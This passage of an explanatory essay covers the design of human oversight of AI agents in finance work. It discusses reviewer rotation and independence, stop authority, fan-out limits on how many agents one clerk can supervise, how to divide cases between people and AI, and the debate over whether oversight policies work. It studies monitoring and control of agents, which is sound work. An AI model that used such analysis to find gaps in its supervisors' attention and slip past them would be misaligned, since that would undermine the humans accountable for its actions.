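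Rotation takes time because each new person has to work out what the agents have been doing. If two clerks swapped every half-hour, they might spend much of their time catching up. They could instead swap after each payment run, when there is less unfinished work to explain.

A firm should also make sure that the person who reviews an agent's work doesn't gain when it is approved. Accountants already follow this principle when they stop the person who sets up a supplier from also approving its payments. A sales manager whose bonus depends on keeping a supplier happy shouldn't decide whether that supplier's disputed invoice is correct. But an independent reviewer may know less about the case, so the firm has to give them the documents and enough time to read them.

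Where separation is impractical, the firm can at least change what it rewards. In Microsoft's phishing trial, Bono gave security analysts four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email, because missing an attack is worse. But the analysts' pay also depended on speed. A clerk with a daily target for released invoices has a similar reason to hurry, but gets no extra points for catching errors.

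Finally, the clerk needs the authority to stop work. A hold should take effect immediately, and the finance manager should have to write down a reason before lifting it. The firm shouldn't punish a clerk for a reasonable hold that turns out to be unnecessary. This recommendation follows from Sterz and colleagues' argument about causal power, and no experiment has measured how many bad payments it would prevent. The firm can easily check whether a hold works by placing one on a test payment.

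Mitchell and colleagues point out that, unlike measures that depend on the operator's judgement in the moment, breaks, rotation and separate roles still work when that judgement is getting worse. A tired operator may not notice the decline.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Even a well-designed job becomes impossible with too many agents. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a quantity called fan-out:

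maximum number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long an agent can safely run without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. If an operator can leave each agent alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes with it, the operator can supervise at most 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents, because there is time to deal with four others while one runs unattended.

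This limit assumes that the agents take turns perfectly. In practice, two may need attention at once, and one has to wait. The table shows how long it waits under a standard queueing model in which both times vary randomly around the same averages.

| Agents | Share of the clerk's time spent on them | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes |

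With five agents, an agent waits longer on average than the five minutes of attention it needs. The wait only loses time if the agent has stopped to ask a question, but it can do more harm if the agent is writing to suppliers with the wrong information.

Switching between agents lowers the limit further. If the clerk needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the interaction time rises to seven minutes and the limit falls to 20/7 + 1, or about 3.9. The clerk can therefore supervise only three agents properly.

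Simultaneous failures are worse still. Agents that use the same model may all start making the same mistake after an update. If all five fail at once and each takes 15 minutes to sort out, the clerk won't get to the last one for an hour. The firm should plan for how many agents the clerk can handle when they all fail together, or make sure the clerk can stop all of them at once.

Neglect time is also easy to overestimate, because an agent can make a serious mistake without stopping to ask anything. The time between interruptions can therefore be longer than the time an agent can safely run alone. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated checker than it did under the previous default. If a firm took this to mean that the clerk's neglect time had risen from 20 minutes to 180, the formula would allow 37 agents. To estimate safe neglect time,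 the firm would have to study when errors occur and how quickly someone must catch them to prevent damage.

An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. This is only one programmer's habit, and it doesn't show that he catches the agents' mistakes. The clerk also needs time for unaided practice and audits, so the firm shouldn't schedule agent supervision for the whole day.

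### Dividing cases between people and machines

With all these changes, a person and an AI system still work on the same cases. Some economists think it is often better to give each case entirely to one or the other.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports on 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

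The radiologists gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight it would have deserved as independent evidence. They also mistakenly treated it as independent, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. The clerk could make this second mistake by feeling reassured when an agent's reading of a number matches their own, even though both readings come from the same blurred scan.

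The researchers concluded that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. They also calculated that many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI help if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Training might therefore be valuable, but they did not test it. They left open whether the result applies to generative AI.

Radiologists who give the AI too little weight have the opposite problem from a clerk who approves everything. Asking them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's might make them less willing to change it, so a firm should know whether its operators rely on the AI too much or too little before it adds that step.

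Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out a rule for dividing cases and tested it on fact-checking. Suppose an AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, and its probabilities are accurate on average. Following the AI will then be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). If people who see *x* judge a share *V*(*x*) of such statements correctly, the AI should decide alone whenever

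max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*).

The first experiment measured *V*(*x*) using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and 1,501 people recruited online. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, the AI did better alone. A second experiment compared different ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
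| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Nearly all the benefit came from giving each statement to the right decision-maker. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements added almost nothing.

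Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. People would still decide 13.9% of the statements, but their decisions would raise accuracy only 0.4 percentage points above the AI's 86.4%. Having people decide every statement with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The participants were also members of the public, and experts might add more.

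Microsoft's phishing agent is an example of such a division. It closes the reported emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts review only the rest. In Microsoft's trial, 167 analysts sorted 25 emails each, and Bono used their decisions to calculate how well this arrangement would perform. The 6.5-fold gain in attacks found per minute assumes an agent that makes no errors. If the agent found 80% of attacks, its warnings were right 80% of the time, and a fifth of the emails were malicious, analysts would still find about three times as many attacks per minute as they would alone. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not reviewing the emails the agent had closed.

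The analysts in the trial did see those emails, and the agent's verdict influenced them.

| Emails the agent cleared | Analysts who saw its verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless emails wrongly reported as attacks | 14% | 35% |

The two groups were about equally good at telling attacks from harmless emails (*d*′ of about 1.2 and 1.3). The verdict mainly made analysts more reluctant to report an attack.

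Bono concludes that having people review cleared emails brings little benefit, but the value of that review depends on how much damage a missed attack would do. Out of 100 attacks, the less accurate agent would flag 80, and analysts would confirm about 70 of those. If analysts also reviewed the cleared emails, they would find about 11 more attacks but would have to read five times as many emails. A firm that could lose a great deal from one attack might decide the extra reading was worthwhile, or have analysts review a sample without seeing the agent's verdict.

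The clerk's firm could divide its invoices in the same way. In the February test, the agents got 12 of 80 foreign-currency matches wrong, 5 of 60 part deliveries and 3 of the other 860. If the clerk is 95% accurate when matching by hand, the clerk should take the foreign-currency invoices and probably the part deliveries, and leave the rest to the agents. The clerk would make about 7 errors on those 140 invoices and the agents 3 on the others, so total errors would fall from 20 to about 10.

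If the clerk's accuracy had slipped to 85%, however, the clerk would make about 21 errors and the total would rise to 24, more than if the agents did all the work. The clerk therefore still needs training when the work is divided. Dividing the work gives the clerk regular practice on the hardest invoices, as long as someone tells the clerk which matches were wrong.

### Can human oversight do what policy asks of it?

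In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight that many of the policies call for. He thinks such policies can also do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for it. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

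Green was writing about government decisions, where the people affected often can't go elsewhere. A building-supplies firm doesn't need public approval to match invoices, but it can still ask for evidence before it counts the clerk's approval as a safeguard.

Mitchell and colleagues share many of Green's doubts about current practice but think better design and organisation can make human oversight work. They want developers and employers to combine several measures, and they answer three objections.

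One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their evidence that supervision is already wearing people down is weaker. It includes personal accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

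Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. One reply is that these are necessary, but people need spare attention to use them. Better explanations also can't make up for an exhausting shift or an operator who lacks the skill for the job.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated a system that well aligned, current rules still require oversight, and agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. These are good reasons to keep people responsible for an agent's goals and limits, but weaker reasons to have them approve each command, which Anthropic's checker already does better than people do.

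Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and Anthropic still wants people to review the riskiest changes. They disagree more about how much of an agent's work requires judgement. A firm can partly settle this for a particular job by planting the same errors in the work that the clerk and the automated check review, then comparing how many each catches. If neither catches enough, the agent shouldn't have permission to take the action being checked.
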